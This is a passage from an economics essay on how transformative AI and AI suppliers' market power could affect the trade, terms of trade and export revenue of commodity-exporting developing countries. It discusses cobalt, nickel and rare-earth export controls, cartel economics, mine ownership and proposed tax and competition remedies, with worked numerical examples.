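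AI Frontiers cites a forecast that India will lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs within three years, or about 9 per cent of the nearly six million jobs in its technology and outsourcing industry. The price of the service could fall faster than employment. If a Manila call centre spends $10 an hour on a worker who handles six routine calls, and an AI system can handle each call for 50 cents, customers will pay no more than $3 for that hour's work. The exporter then faces a near-perfect substitute whose price it cannot match, as indigo growers did with synthetic indigo. Difficult calls, where customers still want a person, would be harder to replace, like the natural rubber in aircraft tyres.

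Cheaper software and office work would directly hurt the Philippines' terms of trade. Most commodity exporters sell few of these services, so their terms of trade would improve, but they would lose another alternative to exporting crops and minerals.

### Opposed forecasts

AI Frontiers expects transformative AI to shut poor countries out of both digital work and manufacturing, because machines would do digital work almost for free and manufacturing would need equipment that these countries cannot afford. With fewer workers in export industries, fewer people would also learn skills there and take them to other firms. AI Frontiers reports that some experts expect Bangladesh to lose up to 60 per cent of its garment jobs in 15 years.

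The opposite forecast is that richer buyers in AI-leading countries will import far more, and that exporters with good ports, power and factories, such as Vietnam and Indonesia, will supply them. The Bangladeshi figure, a loss of 60 per cent of jobs in 15 years, works out at about 6 per cent a year. If the experts assumed a constant volume of clothing, sales growth of about 6 per cent a year would offset the loss. World growth of 10 per cent a year would produce that if the income elasticity were 0.6 and production stayed in Bangladesh. At today's growth of 3 per cent, clothing sales would grow by under 2 per cent a year, and most of the job losses would remain. But this optimistic forecast covers countries that already export manufactures. A country that sells only cocoa would see higher demand for cocoa but would not gain a garment industry.

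FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* agrees that AI ends the route to development through labour-intensive factories, but expects exports to keep driving growth. AI would raise output in farming, mining and industries that process local raw materials, such as battery and steel plants. Tourism, film and music would bring in more foreign currency, and export earnings would pay for teachers, nurses and builders. Relatively few people would lose existing jobs, since manufacturing employs only 7.4 per cent of workers in sub-Saharan Africa and 10.8 per cent in South America, against 22 per cent in Vietnam. The paper presents this as a framework that still needs modelling, and doesn't consider what happens to commodity prices if dozens of countries expand the same exports at once.

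Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of constraint on poor countries: geography, government and trade. AI looks most helpful with geographic constraints, such as tropical diseases, poor soils and unreliable weather forecasts. Its effect on government is mixed, because the same tools can catch tax cheats or track dissidents. In trade, it threatens the route that has most reliably made poor countries rich. Rethink Priorities suspects that AI will do most to ease the constraints that matter least for long-run growth. It bases this view on the development literature rather than a model, and calls for formal modelling of AI's effects on trade.

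Rodrik no longer sees manufacturing as the main source of growth, for reasons that apply even without AI. He argues in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, a May 2026 column in Social Europe, that modern factories need skills and infrastructure that poor countries lack. Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since 1994, yet its productivity has declined. Rodrik estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers are in jobs that neither require a degree nor face foreign competition, and he would rather make shops, restaurants and repair businesses more productive. The column cites research by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti, who found that such local services, rather than software exports, drove India's growth.

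This may well be the better plan for jobs, but it does not solve a commodity exporter's trade problem. A more productive restaurant in Lusaka raises Zambian incomes and therefore demand for imported telephones, which copper exports still have to pay for. Mexico, by contrast, has varied exports but weak growth. A country that wants protection from commodity prices needs other export revenue, which a highly automated factory can provide with few workers. According to VoxDev's *Industrial development*, manufacturing strategies remain useful for productivity and exports even if they bring fewer jobs. But highly automated factories gain little from low wages, so they will be built where power is cheap or where a port or ore is nearby, which favours Chile or Guinea over Malawi.

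### More sellers of the same crops

In Deaton and Laroque's model, low rural wages keep tropical crops cheap. Factory jobs could raise those wages, so losing the chance to industrialise would affect crop prices first by keeping wages low. Suppose labour makes up half the cost of cocoa, and new factories in the cocoa-growing countries raise rural wages by 40 per cent. The price of cocoa then rises by about 20 per cent in the long run. If nobody builds the factories, growers miss that rise, though price records will not show the loss.

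New growers would also enter the market. Vietnam raised its coffee output more than tenfold during the 1990s, to over a tenth of world production, and by 2001 inflation-adjusted coffee prices were at their lowest in decades. Prices also fell because Brazil planted more and international export quotas had lapsed in 1989. Still, the case shows that one poor country with suitable land can change a world price. Vietnam later moved into making telephones and shoes, but a country that started today might have to keep planting coffee.

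Suppose that over ten years, newcomers add 1 percentage point a year to the world supply of a crop at given prices. With a demand response (d) of 0.2 and a supply response (u) of 0.3, the price falls by 2 per cent a year relative to its previous path. Existing growers cut their output by 0.6 per cent a year, so they earn about 23 per cent less after a decade. The FII Institute's plan has the same weakness. If AI added 2 points a year to supply growth in all exporting countries, the price would fall by 4 per cent a year and volume would rise by only 0.8 per cent, so earnings would fall by about 3.2 per cent a year. World growth of 10 per cent instead of 3 would more than offset this, because at an income elasticity of 0.6 it would add 4.2 points to yearly demand growth. The plan is therefore much safer if AI is transformative than if it helps farms and mines but adds little to world growth.

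Garment workers who lose their jobs are less likely to add to the supply of copper or oil. A large mine costs billions of dollars and employs few people, so they can't start one and few could find work in one, though some might dig for gold or cobalt by hand. Governments short of foreign currency could still license more mines on easier terms.

More sellers also make it harder for exporters to raise prices together. Suppose a group of countries grows 80 per cent of a crop, the price elasticity of demand (d) is 0.4 and the supply elasticity of other growers (u) is 0.3. If the group cuts its exports by 10 per cent, the price rises by about 17 per cent and the group earns roughly 6 per cent more. If newcomers have reduced the group's share to half, the same cut raises the price by only 9 per cent, and the group earns about 2 per cent less.

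## Ownership, cartels and bargaining power between states

Coffee and cocoa growers have rarely managed to raise prices together for long, but oil exporters did. In October 1973 the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) restricted supply, and fuel prices rose by 130 per cent relative to other commodities within a year, according to Keller. Many member governments had stopped granting concessions to Western oil companies and were taking shares in existing concessions. They therefore kept much of the extra money, which would otherwise have gone to foreign shareholders.

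### If minerals had followed the oil price

Keller simulated what would have happened if the prices of mining products had followed fuel prices from 1970 to 2025. The outcome is net foreign wealth, which is what a country's residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country. Leaving out a correction for changes in asset values, the simulation calculates it each year as

W = [W₋₁ + r·(W₋₁ − A₋₁) + T + I] / G

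where W₋₁ is the previous year's simulated wealth, A₋₁ the previous year's actual wealth, r the world rate of return on foreign assets, T the trade balance at the new prices, I actual income and transfers from abroad, and G one plus the growth rate of GDP. Everything except r and G is a share of GDP.

In this simulation, sub-Saharan Africa's foreign wealth reaches about +1,400 per cent of GDP in 2025, compared with an actual −43 per cent. When Keller lets fuel prices rise only as fast as prices in general, the foreign wealth of the Middle East and North Africa is −377 per cent of GDP instead of +75 per cent.

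Much smaller price changes also matter, because they add up over decades. Sub-Saharan Africa's trade surplus in mining products was about 4 per cent of GDP in 2025. If it had been that large for 55 years, prices 40 per cent higher would have added 1.6 per cent of GDP a year, or 88 per cent of GDP in total, even if returns only kept pace with growth. Keller finds that a 40 per cent price rise would have made the region a net creditor.

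The simulation's main weakness is that buyers purchase the same quantity at any price. Suppose the price of a metal triples and stays there. With a long-run price elasticity of demand of 0.5, buyers take 42 per cent less of it, so revenue rises by 73 per cent instead of 200 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, revenue doesn't rise at all. Mines in Australia and Canada would also expand. Keller acknowledges that such reactions would substantially reduce the gains, and treats the results as upper bounds.

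The simulation also assumes that countries save every extra dollar abroad and that foreign mining companies take none of it. In another version, governments spend all the gains on education and health. If mineral prices follow fuel prices, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa reaches about €32,000, compared with an actual level below €5,000. But a 40 per cent price rise hardly changes the region's growth. Mineral prices would have to be five times as high throughout before the region started catching up with middle-income countries.

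### Two centuries of unequal exchange

Keller adapted the method of *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025), which reconstructs trade, income and transfers between 57 territories from 1800 to 2025. Europe's foreign wealth reached about 70 per cent of its GDP by 1914, although Europe never ran a trade surplus in the preceding century. Tribute and tax revenue from colonies paid for the first foreign assets, and income from those assets later paid for imports and further investment.

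In their simulations, commodity prices 20 per cent higher between 1800 and 1914 would have made Europe a large debtor and South Asia and Latin America large creditors. Abolishing colonial transfers would have had a smaller effect. They consider the price rise modest because unpaid forced labour in cotton and other commodities was worth more. Prices 20 per cent higher between 1970 and 2025 would have given sub-Saharan Africa more foreign wealth relative to its GDP than East Asia has.

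These results show how much commodity prices matter, but not that exporters could have bargained for higher ones. Ending forced labour would have raised the cost of cotton directly, whereas a mining ministry today has to persuade buyers to pay more when they can go elsewhere.

Transfers have also changed direction. Since 1970 they have run from North to South, mostly as money that migrants send home, according to the discussion of this work in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Uneven development without social relations*.

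*Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy* estimates that in 2021 rich economies obtained 826 billion more hours of labour through trade than they supplied, worth €16.9 trillion at rich-country wages. Poorer countries could not recover that full sum by bargaining, because part of the wage gap reflects better machinery and infrastructure in rich countries, and buyers would purchase far less if exports were priced at rich-country wages.

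### What a cartel needs

A group of exporters earns more by selling less only if the price rises by a larger percentage than sales fall, which requires the price elasticity of demand for the group's own exports to be below 1. That elasticity is lower when there are few outside suppliers and few substitutes. For the Congo's cobalt, the earlier formula gave about 0.6. If AI made cobalt easier to replace and the elasticity of world demand (d) doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the Congo's elasticity would rise to 1.1, and cutting exports would reduce its revenue.

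Exporters must also be able to hold back what they don't sell. Ore can stay in the ground for free, but cocoa trees bear fruit whatever the quota, and the beans spoil. Buyers' stocks weaken a cartel because they let factories wait out a short ban. The International Tin Council, run jointly by consumers and producers, held up the tin price by buying metal until it ran out of money in 1985. The price then roughly halved.

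Each member is also tempted to sell more than its quota. OPEC's influence has weakened since the 1970s, partly because members exceeded their quotas and partly because American companies learned to extract oil from shale.

### Congolese cobalt

The Congo could restrict the supply of cobalt on its own because it mined about three-quarters of the world's total. In February 2025, with prices at a nine-year low, it banned exports. In October it replaced the ban with export quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, according to S&P Global (2025). That is less than half of what the country mined in 2024.

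The price of cobalt hydroxide, the Congo's main cobalt export, rose from $5.60 a pound just before its export ban to $25.60 in January 2026 (S&P Global). It peaked in April and then fell by almost half (MiningMX, *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse*, 2026). The Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024.

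With 58 per cent less to sell, exporters earn more than they did at the low before the ban only if the price is at least 2.4 times as high, or about $13 a pound. The price was far above that early in 2026, but after the fall it was probably around $14, so nearly all the gain had gone. Without the restrictions, though, the glut might have pushed the price below $5.60.

The Congo's regulator blamed slower consumption, growing stocks and speculation. Traders also worried about recycled cobalt. They told Argus Media that Indonesian cobalt would only narrow the shortage, partly because the nickel in it makes it unsuitable for some refining processes. According to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026), the regulator suspended exports again from 30 November 2026 and will review the ban after four months. The longer a high price lasts,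 the more carmakers will switch to the cobalt-free batteries already on sale.

### Indonesian nickel

Indonesia used export bans to make companies process ore domestically. It banned exports of nickel ore and bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in 2014, relaxed the rules in 2017 and banned nickel ore exports again in 2020. Keller cites research by Bosker and co-authors that found buyers of bauxite easily switched to other suppliers, but buyers of nickel ore did not.

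Indonesia's first ban raised the price of nickel from about $14,000 a tonne in January 2014 to over $19,000 in May, but the price averaged less than $10,000 in 2016. The lasting change was in what Indonesia sold. Chinese companies built smelters there, and exports of nickel products grew from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022, according to the government.

Those smelters then oversupplied the market. Nickel fell to $15,510 a tonne on 2 October 2026, its lowest price of the year (Juwita 2026, *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells*). That is about 15 per cent above its January 2020 price, though below it after inflation. Indonesia now mines around 60 per cent of the world's nickel, but controlling the price has proved much harder than gaining that share, as Home (2026) argues in *Indonesia's nickel curbs struggle to convince markets*.

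One reason is that Indonesia's quotas hardly limit output. In August the nickel miners' association expected quotas of 260–270 million tonnes of ore for 2026, down from 379 million in 2025 (Mining Weekly, *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted*, 2026). By December it put approved quotas at 372 million, although mines had produced at most 230 million in ten months (East Money's report on Indonesian nickel quotas, 2026, in Chinese). Smelters were also importing 22–25 million tonnes of ore over the year. The government plans to allow only 225–250 million tonnes in 2027 (Shangbao Indonesia's report on the 2027 quota, 2026, in Chinese), but strict enforcement would leave some of the new smelters short of ore.

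### Chinese rare earths

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Since April 2025 it has required exporters to get a licence for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets of electric cars and missiles. European dysprosium prices roughly tripled within weeks, to about $850 a kilogram, while prices inside China changed much less. In October 2025 China announced wider controls, but suspended them after talks with the United States and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

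China's earlier export controls raised prices only briefly. In 2010 it cut its rare-earth export quotas by about 40 per cent, and some prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011. Buyers then used less, mines opened or reopened in Australia and California, and most of the gain disappeared within two years.

China now uses its export controls mainly as leverage in disputes over tariffs and technology, so export revenue is a poor measure of their success. A country that only mines ore could not copy them, because China's power comes from its refineries. Myanmar, for example, mines rare earths but sells them to Chinese refiners, so it gains little from high prices in Europe.

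### Who owns the mine

A higher mineral price improves an exporter's commodity terms of trade by the same amount whether the state or foreign shareholders own the mine, but the country's income rises less if the owners are foreign. Suppose that copper rises from $10,000 to $12,500 a tonne and mining costs stay the same. A government that charges a 5 per cent royalty and a 30 per cent tax on the remaining profit collects about $840 of the extra $2,500. If the mine is entirely foreign-owned, the other $1,660 goes to its owners abroad.

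For a country whose copper exports are worth 20 per cent of GDP, a 25 per cent price rise is worth 5 per cent of GDP by the usual calculation. If foreigners own all the mines, only about 1.7 per cent of GDP stays in the country. But foreign ownership protects the country when the price falls, because the owners then bear two-thirds of the loss.

The government's share can be smaller in practice. If the company sells its copper to its own trading arm in a low-tax country at 10 per cent below the market price, the government loses about $420 a tonne, half of what it gained from the price rise.

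In the Congo, the largest cobalt export quotas belong to China's CMOC, Switzerland's Glencore and Luxembourg's Eurasian Resources Group. The royalty on cobalt is 10 per cent and the profit tax 30 per cent, so the state normally receives about 37 cents of each extra dollar from a higher price, not counting income from its shares in some mines. The 2018 mining code also puts a 50 per cent tax on "super profits" when prices rise well above those assumed in a mine's feasibility study, so the state's legal share of a large price rise can be higher. The government is trying to get more, and in June 2026 the regulator said it would transfer unused company quotas to a state-controlled entity, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026).

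State ownership keeps profits in the country only if the industry is profitable. The Zambian state owned the copper mines for most of the period in which their output collapsed. OPEC members' oil was cheap enough to produce that it stayed profitable even under poor management.

### The price of imported AI

Commodity exporters' terms of trade also depend on the market power of the companies that sell to them. Korinek and Stiglitz note that market power in AI is concentrated in the United States and China. If AI lowered the cost of making a tractor by 30 per cent and the price fell by as much, a cocoa exporter could buy 43 per cent more tractors with the same harvest. If AI suppliers charged the manufacturer two-thirds of that saving, the tractor would be only 10 per cent cheaper and the exporter could buy 11 per cent more.

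Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports all its AI from one foreign company. The company can charge a usage fee per unit of output and an access fee per firm. Some industries can adopt AI, and those that do stop employing unskilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down wages there.

The country's real income with AI, relative to its income without AI, is

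(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × income ratio

where α is the share of spending on the industries that use AI, F a firm's domestic fixed cost, φ the access fee, and σ how easily customers switch between firms' products. The usage fee raises the new unit cost. The access fee reduces the number of firms, so customers have less choice. Both fees lower national income because the money goes abroad.

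Suppose that α is 0.3 and σ is 4. If AI halves unit costs, with no access fee and no change in money income, real income rises by 23 per cent. Suppose instead that the supplier charges so much that unit costs fall by only 17 per cent and adds an access fee half as large as F, and that money income falls by 5 per cent. Real income is then over 3 per cent lower than without AI. Each firm still adopts AI because doing so is profitable for it, and it ignores the effect on wages and on payments abroad.

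Displaced workers can lose twice. Their wages fall when AI arrives, and if the AI supplier later raises its fee, industries that use AI charge them higher prices without hiring them back. Capping only one of the supplier's two fees doesn't solve this, because the supplier can raise the other.

The model illustrates these effects without estimating their size, and it contains no commodity exports. A single supplier is also an extreme case, because rival companies and freely downloadable AI models limit what anyone can charge. Athey and Scott Morton cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that followers can catch up quickly. If a downloadable model does the same job for a dollar, a leading company can charge more only if its own model is better or more reliable. A poor country would still need chips and electricity to run a downloadable model, and governments can restrict chip exports,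 as in the IMF's limited-access scenario.

### Tax rules, access to technology and processing at home

Korinek and Stiglitz propose global rules that would let developing countries tax the profits that digital companies earn from customers there. Companies now shift much of this profit to low-tax countries. One alternative is to divide a company's worldwide profit between countries by a formula, but Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales could put developing countries at a disadvantage. If an AI company earned $100 billion in profit and made 0.1 per cent of its sales in Ghana, a formula based on sales would assign Ghana $100 million of the profit, and a 25 per cent tax would raise $25 million. If Ghana had 0.4 per cent of the company's users, a formula based on users would raise $100 million at the same tax rate.

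Powerful countries have reasons to resist rules that would reduce their companies' profits. About 140 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but the United States later obtained an exemption from much of it for its companies. The home countries of AI companies gain from the high prices those companies charge abroad, so they have little incentive to enforce competition on behalf of foreign customers.

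A small country cannot do much alone, because a supplier can leave its market. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest a joint competition authority for developing countries, similar to the European Union's. Such an authority could negotiate usage and access fees for all of them. Unlike a cocoa cartel, it would not have to hold back any exports. But lower AI fees would mainly help countries that use a lot of AI, and many commodity exporters still use little.

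Processing commodities at home can raise export earnings even if the world price doesn't change. Indonesia could bring nickel processing home by banning ore exports because buyers had few other sources of ore. A country with 5 per cent of the market would mostly drive its customers elsewhere with such a ban, as happened with Indonesian bauxite. Smelters also need cheap electricity and a lot of capital, and foreigners who supply the capital take much of the profit. An ore export ban also lowers the price miners receive at home, so some of the smelters' gain is a loss to miners.

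Nievas and Piketty favour broader reforms, including exchange rates closer to purchasing power, a common international currency, and a tax on large trade surpluses. These would affect commodity exporters far more than any rule about AI, but the countries that benefit from current arrangements would have to agree to them.

The most direct remedy would be for countries that gain from AI to compensate those that lose. But there is no world government to tax the winners, and Korinek and Stiglitz point out that national governments answer to their own citizens. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income as aid in 2024. If they gave the same share of their gains from AI, about $3 of every $1,000 gained would go abroad. Migrants send home more than these countries give in aid, but those payments would fall if AI replaced the migrants' jobs.

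Exporters of scarce minerals can bargain for more than aid. The United States and China compete for the Congo's cobalt and copper. A partnership between the United States and the Congo, signed in December 2025, gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain mineral projects and promotes investment in mines and infrastructure. A government in that position could also ask for computing capacity or a limit on AI fees. Malawi, which sells mostly tobacco, has much less to offer.
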